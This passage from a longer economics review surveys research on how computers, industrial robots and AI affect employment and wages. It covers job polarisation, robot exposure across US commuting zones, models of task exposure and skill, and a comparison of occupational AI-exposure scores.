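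How much of the shift towards graduates this explains depends on the method. Autor, Levy and Murnane estimated how many graduates each mix of tasks requires, then used the change in tasks to estimate the change in demand for graduates. Computers account for 20% to 25% of the shift from 1970 to 1998 if one counts only movement between occupations. Adding changes within occupations and starting in 1980 raises the figure to 60% to 90%. The abstract gives 60% for the whole period, while an earlier version from 2001 gave 30% to 40%.

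The higher figures may be too high because they use the change in tasks that the regressions predict from computer use, which is larger than the change the DOT examiners recorded. The recorded task changes, whatever their cause, explain about 40% of the shift since 1980 at σ = 1.4. An estimate between a fifth and a half seems more reasonable than 60%, though even that range assumes that nothing else about an industry influenced its adoption of computers.

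### The shrinking middle

These predictions imply job polarisation, since clerks and assemblers tend to earn mid-range wages and cleaners low ones. The skill-bias hypothesis instead predicts that the least skilled workers lose most.

In the 2003 paper, the measure of non-routine manual work fell in every decade, although the fall had almost stopped by the 1990s. Autor and Dorn (2013), in *The Growth of Low-Skill Service Jobs*, did find growth in low-skill work, in service occupations such as cooks, cleaners, carers and security guards. The share of US working hours in these jobs grew by 30% between 1980 and 2005, after being flat or falling for three decades. Among workers without a college education, the share grew by more than half.

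In their explanation, computers push less educated workers out of routine jobs and make goods cheaper. If people do not readily give up haircuts and restaurant meals for cheaper goods, demand for services holds up, and the displaced workers can move into service jobs, where wages need not fall.

Autor and Dorn tested this by dividing the country into 722 commuting zones, areas where people both live and work. Some had many routine jobs in 1980 because of the industries they had specialised in decades before. Those places later adopted more personal computers, lost more routine jobs, gained more service jobs and attracted more graduates. The comparison is valid only if places with many clerks and assemblers had no other reason to change in this way. Autor and Dorn address this by predicting each zone's share of routine jobs from its industries in 1950, before computers mattered.

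The pattern also appears outside the United States. Goos, Manning and Salomons (2014), in *Explaining Job Polarization*, studied 16 western European countries from 1993 to 2010. The share of employment in the nine middle-paid occupation groups fell by 9.3 percentage points, while the share in the four lowest-paid groups rose by 3.7 points and the share in the eight highest-paid rose by 5.6. They attribute much more of this shift to the routine content of the jobs than to firms moving work abroad. Minimum wages and unions differ a great deal across these countries, so a shared technology is a more natural explanation than any one country's policies.

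### Does polarisation explain wages?

If demand for routine work falls, its relative pay should fall too, but the evidence on pay is mixed. Autor and Dorn estimate that real hourly wages in service occupations rose by about 11% for workers without a college education between 1980 and 2005, which fits that prediction. However, low earners lost ground to the middle in the 1980s, and in the 2000s low-wage jobs grew in number without their pay catching up.

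Mishel, Shierholz and Schmitt (2013), in *Don't Blame the Robots*, argue that the theory fails to explain wage inequality. In their data, middle-wage occupations had been shrinking since the 1950s, including in decades when inequality was not growing, and much of the growth in inequality was among people in the same occupation. Hunt and Nunn (2019), in *Is Employment Polarization Informative about Wage Inequality and Is Employment Really Polarizing?*, sorted workers by their own wages instead of their occupation's average wage, which other studies use. By this measure, the share of workers earning middle wages has fallen since 1973, but the share earning low wages has also fallen slightly, and only the share earning high wages has grown.

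Average pay by occupation can mislead in the other direction. When a firm halves its clerical staff, it probably keeps the best clerks, so the average clerk's wage may hold steady while the clerks who left earn less elsewhere. *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2022) avoids this problem by following groups of workers defined by education, age, sex and other characteristics that stay the same when people switch jobs. Wages fell relative to other groups for those that had specialised in routine work in industries that then automated quickly, and this accounts for 50% to 70% of the change in the US wage structure between 1980 and 2016.

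Much of the gap between these estimates comes from what each side counts. If a former machinist now stocks shelves for less pay, Acemoglu and Restrepo's figures include the loss in the wages of that worker's demographic group, while a comparison of occupations hardly captures it. Tracking workers seems the better test of what a technology did to them, but Acemoglu and Restrepo infer automation partly from a fall in labour's share of industry income, which can have other causes. The evidence that routine jobs declined is considerably firmer than the evidence on how much this affected pay.

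### Industrial robots

Industrial robots are programmable machines that weld, paint, assemble or move materials without a human operator. They rely on computers but do a much narrower range of work than computers do. The car industry alone used nearly two-fifths of them in the period economists have studied most closely.

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, estimated their effect on American workers between 1990 and 2007. Data on robots exist for industries but hardly at all for towns, so they worked out each commuting zone's exposure from the industries it had:

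exposure of a zone = sum over industries of (industry's share of the zone's employment × growth in robots per thousand workers in that industry).

Suppose car makers added 80 robots per thousand workers and other industries added none. A zone with 10% of its workers in car making would have an exposure of 8, and a zone with 1% would have 0.8. American car makers might have bought robots because of problems, such as poor sales, that would have reduced employment anyway. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore calculated exposure from the growth of robots in the same industries in five European countries, most of which were ahead of the United States in adopting robots.

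One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of the population in work by about 0.4 percentage points in an exposed zone relative to others, or roughly six jobs per robot, and lowered wages by about 0.8%. Gains elsewhere offset part of this loss, since cheaper cars benefit buyers across the country. After allowing for trade between zones, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that the national employment share fell by 0.2 percentage points, or about 3.3 jobs per robot, and wages fell by 0.42%. These national estimates are less certain than the local ones because they also depend on a model of that trade.

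The United States added about one robot per thousand workers over the period, so robots eliminated roughly 400,000 jobs, a small number compared with the overall decline in manufacturing jobs. The zones exposed to robots were mostly not the ones hit hardest by Chinese imports or by the loss of routine office jobs, which makes it easier to separate the effect of robots from that of the other two.

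The losses fell on manufacturing, and within it on the industries that bought the most robots. Machinists, assemblers, welders and material handlers lost the most. Workers without a college degree lost more than graduates, and men lost more than women. Acemoglu and Restrepo found no group of workers whose employment clearly rose. In the task model, non-routine workers should gain when machines take over routine work. The evidence on robots does not fit that prediction very well, at least within the places that adopted them.

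Robots had milder effects in other countries. Graetz and Michaels (2018), in *Robots at Work*, compared industries across 17 countries from 1993 to 2007 and found that robots raised productivity without significantly reducing total hours of work, though low-skilled workers' share of those hours fell. A difference in method may explain part of the contrast, because comparing industries cannot capture the effect on shops and restaurants that lose customers when a local factory cuts jobs.

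Computers and robots both took over work that engineers could reduce to rules, but they affected different workers. Computers mainly affected workers in the middle of the pay scale in nearly every industry, including bookkeepers, cashiers, telephone operators and some production workers. Robots affected production workers, mostly men without degrees, in a few manufacturing industries. Neither technology took over the core work of managers, lawyers or engineers, and computers probably raised demand for them.

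## When does exposure reduce the demand for an occupation, and when does it raise it?

Computers could do part of the work of both bookkeepers and engineers, yet they lowered demand for bookkeepers and probably raised it for engineers. Economists have proposed several mechanisms that raise or lower demand, and more than one can operate at once.

### Cheaper output

A machine that saves labour usually makes the product cheaper, so people buy more of it. Suppose a machine that costs almost nothing halves the labour needed per unit. If wages stay the same, labour is the only other cost and competition forces firms to pass on the saving, the price also halves. If demand has a constant elasticity ε, meaning that a 1% fall in price raises sales by about ε per cent, sales are multiplied by 2^ε and employment by 0.5 · 2^ε.

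| Elasticity of demand ε | Sales, relative to before | Employment, relative to before |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 |

The occupation is equally exposed in every row, but its employment falls by 29% in the first and doubles in the last. Nineteenth-century manufacturing was a case where exposure raised employment, although a growing population and higher incomes also increased sales.

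Most occupations account for only part of the price of what they help to make. If a machine halves the labor needed per unit, but half the price covers materials and other things the machine doesn't affect, the price falls by only a quarter. At a price elasticity of demand (ε) of 2, employment then drops to 0.89 of its old level, and ε would have to exceed 2.4 for employment to grow. Bookkeepers' pay is a tiny part of the price of a car, so cheaper bookkeeping hardly increases car sales. It could raise bookkeepers' employment only if firms used more bookkeeping for each car.

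The example also holds fixed how much labour the machine replaces. In practice, this depends on how easily equipment can substitute for people. *Technology and Labor Displacement* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2023) includes this in a model of tasks. Let ψ be the elasticity of demand for a task's output and ν the elasticity of substitution between equipment and labour, which measures how readily firms replace people with equipment as equipment gets cheaper. Cheaper equipment raises demand for labour in the task if ψ is greater than ν, and lowers it if ψ is less than ν.

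Suppose equipment makes up 40% of a task's cost and its price falls by 10%. The task becomes 4% cheaper, so customers want 4ψ per cent more of it, while firms use 4ν per cent less labour for each unit. With ψ = 1, labour demand falls by 4% if ν = 2 and rises by 2% if ν = 0.5. Kogan and colleagues expect ν to be high in routine tasks, where software can do the work alone, and low in non-routine tasks, where it is a tool for the person doing them. Consistent with this, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses recent US payroll data and finds employment changes concentrated in occupations where AI automates work rather than augments it. An occupation's ν can also change as the technology improves. For example, software that drafts contracts helps lawyers while they still have to check its work, but replaces them once no checking is needed.

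### How exposure spreads across a job's tasks

Most jobs include tasks that a given machine cannot do, and workers can move their time to those. How much this helps depends on exposure concentration, meaning how unevenly exposure is spread across an occupation's tasks.

Two occupations with ten equally important tasks each can both have an average AI exposure of 10% if AI can do a tenth of every task in the first, and all of one task but none of the others in the second. Workers in the second occupation can spend the time they save on the nine tasks that still need a person, and so produce more. In the first, AI makes machines closer competitors in every task that workers might turn to. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, give a basic customer service chatbot as an example of AI that affects most of a job, and automatic filing of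 expense reports as an example of AI that affects a small part of one.

Hampole and colleagues tested the idea on publicly traded companies between 2014 and 2023. They searched LinkedIn profiles for employees who had built AI systems for their firms, and used a language model to extract what each system was for. This produced over a million uses, such as forecasting fraud at JPMorgan Chase or managing the supply chain at Walmart. They compared each use with the task descriptions in O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, and counted a task as exposed if the two were close enough in meaning. Accountants at different firms could therefore have different exposure.

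They also checked whether AI was replacing labour in these tasks. When a task's exposure to a firm's AI was higher by one standard deviation (a measure of how much exposure typically varies), the firm's job advertisements asked for related skills about 2% less often, relative to other tasks. They took this to mean that AI substitutes for people in tasks similar to what it does.

Firms that adopt AI are already larger and more profitable, so a simple comparison with other firms would be misleading. Hampole and colleagues therefore used differences in the universities that firms had always recruited from. If one bank's usual university starts producing many AI graduates and another bank's does not, the first bank can adopt AI more cheaply for reasons unrelated to its own prospects. The approach is sensible, but universities that train more AI specialists may also produce more good programmers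 and analysts, who could help a firm grow without AI.

On these estimates, raising the average exposure of an occupation's tasks by one standard deviation cut its share of a firm's employment by about 14.5% over five years, while raising concentration by one standard deviation increased the share by about 7.5%. An occupation one standard deviation higher on both would therefore lose roughly 7% of its share, about half the loss expected from average exposure alone.

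Well-paid occupations were more exposed on average, but their exposure was more concentrated. Within firms, occupations near the 90th percentile of pay lost about 3.1% of employment relative to those at the bottom. But firms that adopted AI grew faster and employed more people in these occupations, so the best-paid exposed jobs gained a slightly larger share of total employment. Business, financial and engineering occupations lost the most, nearly 2% of their employment share over five years. AI did almost none of the work of food preparation workers, but they lost share too because their employers rarely adopted AI and grew more slowly.

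Shares of employment don't measure total employment. If an adopting firm grows by taking customers from a rival, job losses at the rival offset part of the gain. The sample also ends in 2023, so it mostly covers narrow tools such as fraud models and sales forecasts, and it misses AI that firms bought from outside. An AI system that can write, program and answer customers applies to many more of the tasks in an office job. Exposure would then be higher on average and probably less concentrated in a few tasks, and Hampole and colleagues estimate that both changes reduce demand. The modest net effect of AI in the 2010s is therefore a poor basis for predicting the effect of later systems.

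### Expert and inexpert tasks

The effect of exposure also depends on which tasks the machine takes. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, asked whether automation removes the parts of a job that need expertise or the parts that anyone could do. Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, describe Autor and Thompson's model as a strict hierarchy, in which workers can compete for work that needs less expertise than they have, but not more. Removing the easy tasks makes the remaining work harder on average, so fewer people qualify and those who do earn more. Removing the expert tasks lets more people in and pushes pay down.

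Accounting clerks and inventory clerks both kept routine records, so a measure based on routine tasks would rate both as heavily exposed to computers. If software copies and adds up the accounting clerk's figures, leaving the clerk to work out why two accounts disagree, the job needs more knowledge of accounting than before. But if software tracks the inventory clerk's stock and selects what to reorder, the clerk is left to count and move boxes, which almost anyone can do. In Autor and Thompson's account, pay should rise and employment fall among the accounting clerks, while pay should fall and employment rise among the inventory clerks.

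In the computer era, routine occupations shrank but their wages often rose. We would expect this if computers removed the easier half of the work, whereas a simple fall in demand should have lowered both employment and pay. Autor and Thompson measure expertise by how many specialised words describe an occupation's work. This is a rough proxy, since a good negotiator's job, for example, can be described in very ordinary words.

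Nineteenth-century deskilling also fits the model, because it opened craft work such as shoemaking to people who could not have made a whole shoe. The effect of AI depends largely on which parts of professional work it takes over. Software that reviews documents makes a junior lawyer's job harder to enter, because the work that remains is dealing with clients and more sophisticated legal work. If software instead supplied the legal judgement and left someone to collect the facts, the job would be easier to enter.

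### Lower skill requirements

AI can also make a task easier while leaving it to a person. With a language model, a bad writer can produce a decent letter, while a good writer gains much less. Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, call this simplification. They distinguish it from automation, in which capital does the task, and from augmentation, in which everyone doing the task becomes more productive by the same proportion.

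In their model, a worker whose skill falls short of what a task requires is less productive in it by a factor of

exp(−0.044 · d²),

where d is the shortfall on O*NET's seven-point scale. A worker one point short loses about 4% of productivity, and a worker two points short loses about 16%. Now suppose AI lowers the requirement by one point. The worker who was two points short becomes about 14% more productive, and a worker who already met the requirement gains nothing. The value 0.044 comes from the wages and careers of Americans whom a government survey has followed since 1979.

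Althoff and Reichardt then asked language models to rate how far AI could automate, augment or simplify each of 19,530 tasks, under slow, moderate and rapid progress. They measure inequality by the 90–10 ratio, the wage that 10% of workers exceed divided by the wage that 90% exceed. The ratio falls by 13% in the slow scenario, 24% in the moderate one and 33% in the rapid one. Average wages rise by 28% in the moderate scenario. Augmentation adds about 22 points and automation 8, while simplification subtracts about 3 because people who do easier work learn less from it. But without simplification, inequality would rise slightly instead of falling.

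When AI simplifies an occupation's work, more people can do it, so employment rises and relative pay falls. In the moderate scenario, architecture, engineering and science jobs gain the most employment share and have the largest falls in average wages. Telemarketers, by contrast, lose jobs because AI can do all 12 of their listed tasks.

In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton urged hospitals to stop training radiologists. By 2024, employment of radiologists had grown by 23%, compared with 10% for the average occupation, while their wages had grown by 30%, compared with 37%. Simplification would produce this combination of faster employment growth and slower wage growth, but the example is weak support for the model because the model's prediction covers a broad group of health practitioners, and demand for scans could have grown for other reasons.

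Job advertisements provide better support. From 2022, employers asked for less expertise in the occupations that the language models had rated as easier to simplify. By early 2026, the relative drop in expertise was 0.4 standard deviations for an occupation one standard deviation higher on the rating. These occupations had shown no separate trend before 2022. Several experiments have also found that AI helps weaker workers more than stronger ones, though they compare people who already do the same kind of work. The large fall in inequality also requires that people outside a profession can enter it, and licensing keeps most people out of law whatever software they have.

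The size of the wage gain also depends heavily on the model's assumptions. Althoff and Reichardt estimate from data on AI use in 2024 that adopting AI costs about a quarter of a worker's output, and somewhat more for workers who learn slowly. When they include this cost, the 90–10 ratio still falls by 15%, but the average wage gain shrinks from 28% to 0.3%. The model also has no unemployment, so a clerk whose job disappears always finds other work.

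All this applies to generative AI, which greatly simplifies writing, judgement and time management but barely simplifies installing or repairing equipment. In the November 2025 version of the paper, Althoff and Reichardt compared generative AI with AI-driven robots and concluded that the effects of AI depend on the range of tasks it covers. A robot that could repair equipment would affect the manual work that generative AI mostly does not affect, so there is no reason to expect the same winners.

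### The people already in the job

An occupation can gain from a technology while the people who were already in it lose. Kogan and colleagues measured both effects by linking major US patents to the tasks of each occupation, and then to individual workers' earnings in tax records from 1981 to 2016. They used the language model GPT-4 to sort the tasks into routine and non-routine. They counted a patent as labour-saving for an occupation if its text resembled the occupation's routine tasks, and as labour-augmenting if it resembled the non-routine ones. The same patent could be both. For example, a process for copying DNA was labour-augmenting for biochemists and labour-saving for laboratory technicians.

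The table compares an occupation at the 90th percentile of exposure with one at the median. The figures for individual workers are from the 2023 version of Kogan and colleagues' paper, and the 2025 revision finds the same pattern.

| | Labour-saving technology | Labour-augmenting technology |
|---|---|---|
| Total pay in the occupation within its industry, over ten years | −4.6% | +9.1% |
| Earnings of people already in the job, over five years | −2.5 points | −1.3 points |
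| Earnings of the best-paid 5% among them, over five years | Much the same as for others | −4.2 points |

Labour-saving technology hurt workers of all ages and pay levels about equally. Labour-augmenting technology led firms to hire more people in the occupation, and new entrants earned more, but people already in the job earned slightly less on average. These losses were largest among older workers and those who earned more than their peers.

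Kogan and colleagues explain this by skills that belong to a particular generation of technology. In Kogan and colleagues' model, a labour-augmenting technology changes an existing worker's earnings by

exposure × [demand effect − β − ω · (worker's skill − average skill)].

The demand effect is what the occupation as a whole gains. β is the skill that a typical worker loses when the tools change, and ω determines how often a worker has to start again at a new skill level. An average worker loses little by starting again, but an expert in the old method can lose a lot. An architect who was unusually good at estimating costs by hand could earn less after estimating software arrived, even if firms hired more architects.

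These labels may not carry over to AI. Technology that resembled non-routine tasks was associated with higher employment from 1980 onwards, which supports calling it labour-augmenting. But AI can do some non-routine tasks by itself, so a patent that resembles a non-routine task may now describe a replacement for the worker. In the 2023 version, Kogan and colleagues expected AI to displace mainly office and administrative workers and perhaps to benefit personal financial advisers, but they called these estimates highly speculative.

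An occupation's average pay can hold steady or even rise while every worker loses, if the lower-paid workers leave. Suppose five clerks earn $20 an hour and five earn $30, an average of $25. Software then cuts every clerk's pay by 10%, and the five lower-paid clerks leave. The remaining five earn $27, so average pay has risen by 8% although every clerk is worse off.

Freund and Mann model the reasons why people in the same occupation fare differently. In their view, automation usually changes what people do in a job long before it eliminates the job. Weavers remained numerous after power looms arrived, for example, but spent more of their time fixing faults and coordinating several looms. Suppose a job consists of four tasks that take 20%, 40%, 10% and 30% of the time, and a machine takes over the first. The other three then take 50%, 12.5% and 37.5%. Leaving aside what happens to the price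 of the occupation's output, a worker's wage changes by approximately

share of time on the automated task × (average skill in the remaining tasks − skill in the automated task),

with skills in logarithms and the average weighted by the new shares of time. A worker whose skill is 0.5 higher in the remaining tasks gains 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, or about 10%. A colleague whose skill is 0.5 lower in them loses about 10%. An exposure score would be identical for both.

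Freund and Mann (2026) project that moderate exposure to language models raises wages on average and high exposure lowers them. The biggest gains and the biggest losses both go to people who stay in highly exposed occupations. Those who lose stay because the other jobs they could do rely on the same tasks, so their pay in those jobs falls too. People who avoided an occupation because they were bad at the automated task can move into it and earn more. Freund and Mann had to infer each worker's skills from wages and job changes because no survey measures skill task by task.

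Freund and Mann also project larger gains for low earners than for high earners, but the difference is mild, whereas Althoff and Reichardt project a large fall in inequality. Both teams estimated their models on the same survey, and the gap probably arises mainly because Freund and Mann leave out simplification. The value of social skills rises in Freund and Mann's projections and falls in Althoff and Reichardt's. If AI only takes over information processing, a receptionist who is good with people can spend more time on that part of the job, but their advantage is worth less if AI also helps colleagues who are worse with people.

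Average wages by occupation may be more misleading for AI than for robots. In the 2025 version of their paper, Freund and Mann estimate that workers differ more in their skill at tasks exposed to language models than at tasks exposed to industrial robots. When skills differ more, automation has a larger effect on who works in an occupation, so the occupation's average wage is a less reliable guide to what happened to the people who already worked there.

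## Where does AI exposure fall across occupations?

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University forecast which American jobs computers could take over next. They expected low-paid jobs to be most at risk, which would have continued the pattern set by industrial robots.

Frey and Osborne labeled 70 occupations by hand as fully automatable or not. They then trained a statistical model to reproduce those labels from nine O*NET ratings of things computers did badly, such as negotiating, original thinking and working in awkward positions, and used it to give each of 702 occupations a single probability of automation. In *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, Steele and Cruz (2026) compare seven exposure scores and note that Frey and Osborne's is the only one that treats a job as a single unit instead of a set of tasks, activities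 or abilities.

Frey and Osborne estimated that about 47% of US jobs had a probability above 70% of being automated. They thought machines would struggle with creativity, social intelligence, and handling objects in cluttered surroundings. Well-paid jobs tend to need more creativity and social skill, so they looked safe. The jobs most at risk were not all manual, though, and telemarketers and insurance underwriters ranked at the top.

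Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026), in *Rethinking Automation Risk*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, argue that all three barriers have since weakened. Language models write stories and computer programs, and in a 2024 study people rated jokes by ChatGPT 3.5 as at least as funny as jokes by humans. Other systems detect and respond to emotional cues. Broady and colleagues also use a newer score from *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), which is based on conversations with Microsoft's Copilot. Writing, editing, programming, sales and customer service jobs score highly, though Frey and Osborne had rated many of them as relatively safe.

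The evidence on physical work is weaker. Broady and colleagues cite robots that play badminton and pick up what they have dropped. But Nordqvist (2026), in *Why hands-on jobs remain less exposed to AI*, reports that the winners of a 2025 robotics contest completed only 12.4% of longer household tasks, even in simulation, although the best system completed 89.4% of short ones in a different simulated test. So the barriers to automating the work of managers and programmers have fallen further than the barrier to automating the work of plumbers, which is largely why the ranking changed.

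### Scoring abilities

In *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?*, Felten, Raj and Seamans (2023) start from the abilities a job requires. O*NET describes each occupation by 52 abilities, such as oral expression and arm-hand steadiness. Felten and colleagues used an online survey to judge how closely each of ten AI applications, including translation, image recognition and strategy games, relates to each ability.

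Let x_ij be the relatedness of application i to ability j. The exposure of an ability is the sum over the ten applications:

A_j = x_1j + x_2j + … + x_10j.

The score of occupation k is an average of these exposures. Each ability counts for more if it is prevalent in the occupation (L_jk) and important to it (I_jk):

score_k = Σ_j (A_j · L_jk · I_jk) / Σ_j (L_jk · I_jk).

Suppose there are only two abilities, oral expression with an exposure of 0.9 and arm-hand steadiness with an exposure of 0.1. A telemarketer for whom oral expression counts four times as much as steadiness scores 0.74. A carpenter with the opposite weights scores 0.26.

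This general score dates from 2021. In March 2023, after ChatGPT appeared, Felten and colleagues made a second version that counts only language modelling and leaves out the other nine applications. The two versions have a correlation of 0.979, so most occupations rank similarly in both, but the top of the list changed. Genetic counsellors, financial examiners and actuaries lead the original ranking, while telemarketers lead the language version and college teachers fill 14 of its top 20 places.

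Neither version depends on how good any particular model is, so the scores do not go out of date quickly. They also can't show whether AI can do the work yet. Judges are in the top 20 of both lists because judging draws on reasoning and language, even though courts do not let chatbots give rulings.

Occupations with higher scores pay more, and Steele and Cruz find that this score is more strongly linked to pay than any other score they tested. This is partly because the method counts verbal and reasoning abilities as exposed, and jobs that depend on those abilities usually require a lot of schooling.

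### Rating tasks

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, a study led from OpenAI, used a more concrete test. For each of 19,265 tasks in O*NET, raters decided whether a language model could cut the time a person needs by at least half without lowering the quality. They labelled a task E1 if the model could do this on its own, and E2 if someone would first have to build extra software around it. Everything else was E0. Three scores for an occupation follow from the labels:

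α = share of tasks labelled E1

β = share labelled E1 + 0.5 × share labelled E2

ζ = share labelled E1 + share labelled E2.

If an occupation has ten equally important tasks, two rated E1 and four rated E2, then α is 0.2, β is 0.4 and ζ is 0.6. α is a lower bound on exposure and ζ is an upper bound. Researchers mostly use β, which counts an E2 task, one that needs extra software, as half exposed. When people rated the tasks, the average occupation had an α of 0.14, a β of 0.30 and a ζ of 0.46.

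The raters were GPT-4, the researchers, and people who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI. People and GPT-4 agreed on 81% of tasks for α, but they would have agreed on about 75% by chance, because each group put only about 15% of tasks in E1. The correlation between their ratings was 0.22 for α, 0.59 for β and 0.65 for ζ, so they agreed better on whether AI could help at all than on whether it needed extra software.

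Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that their raters knew language models well but were familiar with few of the occupations. Raters also often saw a general activity without knowing which occupation it belonged to. For example, online merchants "execute sales or other financial transactions" at a computer, while casino cashiers do so face to face. Barbers came out as fairly exposed when every task counted equally, presumably because their official task list includes paperwork as well as haircuts.

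The table shows how the human ratings vary with the preparation a job requires.

| Preparation | Example occupations | Median pay | α | β | ζ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 months | Dishwashers, floor sanders | $30,000 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 3–12 months | Orderlies, bank tellers | $38,000 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 1–2 years | Electricians, medical assistants | $55,000 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
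| 2–4 years | Graphic designers, cost estimators | $77,000 | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| 4 years or more | Lawyers, pharmacists | $82,000 | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.63 |

Exposure rises with preparation until about the level of a bachelor's degree and then levels off or falls slightly. However, occupations that people enter through an apprenticeship have a β of only 0.04, although their median pay is about $56,000. Those that need only short training on the job pay about $33,000 and have a β of 0.21. Mechanised factories had made apprenticeships less valuable, but by this measure the occupations that use them are now among the least exposed to language models.

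The raters assumed the models then available in ChatGPT, which included GPT-3.5 but not GPT-4, and counted image tools only as extra software. Models can now search documents, run code and use databases, so much of the software the raters had to imagine in 2023 now exists. ζ is therefore probably closer than β to what AI could do in late 2026. Using ζ instead of β raises exposure substantially but doesn't change the order of occupations much. On either score, jobs that need a bachelor's degree are about three times as exposed as jobs that need a few months' preparation.

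### Counting what people use AI for

The score that Anthropic published in March 2026 combines what models could do with what people ask Claude to do. It counts a task as covered if β is at least 0.5 and the task appears often enough in work-related conversations with Claude. A covered task then scores

0.5 + 0.5 × (share of the use that is automated).

Use is automated if the person hands the task over to Claude, and augmentative if they work through it with Claude or ask for feedback. A task with only augmentative use scores 0.5, and one with only automated use scores 1. An occupation's score is the average of its task scores, weighted by the time each task takes.

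Suppose a job has three tasks. The first takes half the working day, and people hand it over to Claude in 60% of the cases where they use it, so it scores 0.8. The second takes 30% of the day, and people do it jointly with Claude, so it scores 0.5. Nobody uses Claude for the third. The job's score is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.55.

Language models could speed up 94% of the work in computer and mathematical occupations according to β, but Claude covered only 33%. Computer programmers, who are in this group, had the highest coverage of any occupation, at 75%. Customer service representatives came second, and data entry keyers had 67%. About 30% of workers were in occupations with no coverage, such as cooks, bartenders and motorcycle mechanics.

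Workers in the most exposed quarter earned 47% more than those with no coverage, and 17.4% of them had graduate degrees, compared with 4.5%. But this compares programmers and financial analysts with dishwashers, and it doesn't show whether exposure keeps rising between the middle and the top of the pay scale.

The raw data give the measure some support. Only 3% of Claude use was on tasks that Eloundou and colleagues had rated as not exposed, though these make up over two-fifths of all tasks. But the measure depends on a feasibility rating made for early-2023 models. If a task had a β of zero then and Claude can do it now, its score stays at zero no matter how much people use Claude for it. Anthropic suggests updating the rating.

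Counts of AI use also depend on whether researchers look at what the person wants or what the AI does. Tomlinson and colleagues found no overlap between the two in 40% of Copilot conversations. For example, if someone asks the AI for instructions while repairing something, the conversation adds to the measured exposure of repair work when researchers count the person's goal, but of teaching when they count the AI's action.

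### Where the scores agree

Steele and Cruz compare seven scores, including one of their own, which combines Claude and ChatGPT use, and a 2018 score by Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock of how suitable work is for machine learning. The table leaves out Michael Webb's score, which is based on patents, and adds the language version of the ability score.

| Score | Date | AI that it reflects | Link with pay | Most exposed occupations |
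|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | 2013, published 2017 | Machines weak in dexterity, creativity and social skill | Strongly negative | Telemarketers, insurance underwriters |
| Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock | 2018 | Machine learning before large language models | None | Mechanical drafters, morticians |
| Felten and colleagues, original | 2021 | Ten applications, no particular model | Strongly positive | Genetic counsellors, financial examiners |
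| Felten and colleagues, language version | March 2023 | Language modelling, no particular model | Strongly positive | Telemarketers, college teachers of English |
| Eloundou and colleagues | 2023 | GPT-3.5 and software built around it | Positive | Telephone operators, telemarketers |
| Anthropic | March 2026 | Claude as people used it in August and November 2025 | Positive | Computer programmers, customer service representatives |
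| Steele and Cruz | July 2026 | Claude and ChatGPT as people used them in mid-2025 | Positive | Data warehouse specialists, business intelligence analysts |

(The occupations listed for Eloundou and colleagues come from a version in which GPT-4 rated how completely a model could automate each task. It is almost the same as β at the level of tasks.)

The more recent scores are all positively correlated with pay, but they are not independent. Anthropic's score uses β directly and has a correlation of 0.89 with Steele and Cruz's score, which uses Claude data from the same year. Steele and Cruz also had to assume how much of each task AI could do, from 80% for the tasks that came up most often with Claude down to 5% for those that never came up. The 5% assumption considerably affects the result because it applies to more than 15,000 of the 17,659 tasks.

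The ability score and the task ratings are better evidence of agreement. They rank occupations similarly, although Felten and colleagues asked the public about 52 abilities and Eloundou and colleagues asked specialists and GPT-4 about thousands of tasks. The older scores barely correspond to one another or to the newer ones. When Eloundou and colleagues compared β with several earlier measures at once, occupations with a higher Frey–Osborne probability had slightly lower exposure, other things equal.

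Researchers agree most about which jobs are least exposed to AI. Nordqvist cites a February 2026 analysis by Yale University's Budget Lab, which compared seven measures and found that all of them rated plumbers as minimally exposed but disagreed more about the most exposed jobs. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar finding from comparing two methods, one based on simulations and the other on a written rubric. Both link moderate exposure to reading, writing, speaking and critical thinking, and the skills an occupation requires explain over 70% of the variation in moderate exposure under either method. For high exposure, those skills explain 53% of the variation with the rubric but only 9% with the simulations. The evidence that professionals are broadly exposed is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any list of the ten most exposed professions.

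### Professional work or office work?

AI exposure tends to rise with pay, but not all exposed jobs are professional. Eloundou and colleagues found many low-wage occupations with high exposure and many high-wage occupations with low exposure. Telemarketers, telephone operators and customer service representatives are near the top of the lists, though their jobs are neither professional nor technical in the usual sense.

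Steele and Cruz averaged five AI exposure scores and grouped occupations by field. They left out Frey and Osborne's score because it was too different and Anthropic's because it was too similar to their own.

| | Mostly lower exposure | Mostly higher exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Above-median pay | Doctors, nurses, pharmacists and other health practitioners | Management, finance, computing, engineering, law, education |
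| Below-median pay | Medical assistants, nursing aides | Office and administrative work |

Health practitioners are as professional as lawyers, but much of their work is physical or face to face. The best-paid jobs, such as doctor and chief executive, are near the middle for exposure. Steele and Cruz also sorted occupations by type of work. The most exposed category was what vocational psychologists call conventional work, mostly routine office jobs. Scientific and business jobs had moderate exposure, and physical jobs had the least.

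These averages count each occupation once, regardless of how many people work in it. Conventional jobs employ more Americans than any category except physical work, while scientific and analytical jobs are among the smallest. If the averages counted each worker equally, the exposed group would probably look more clerical and less professional.

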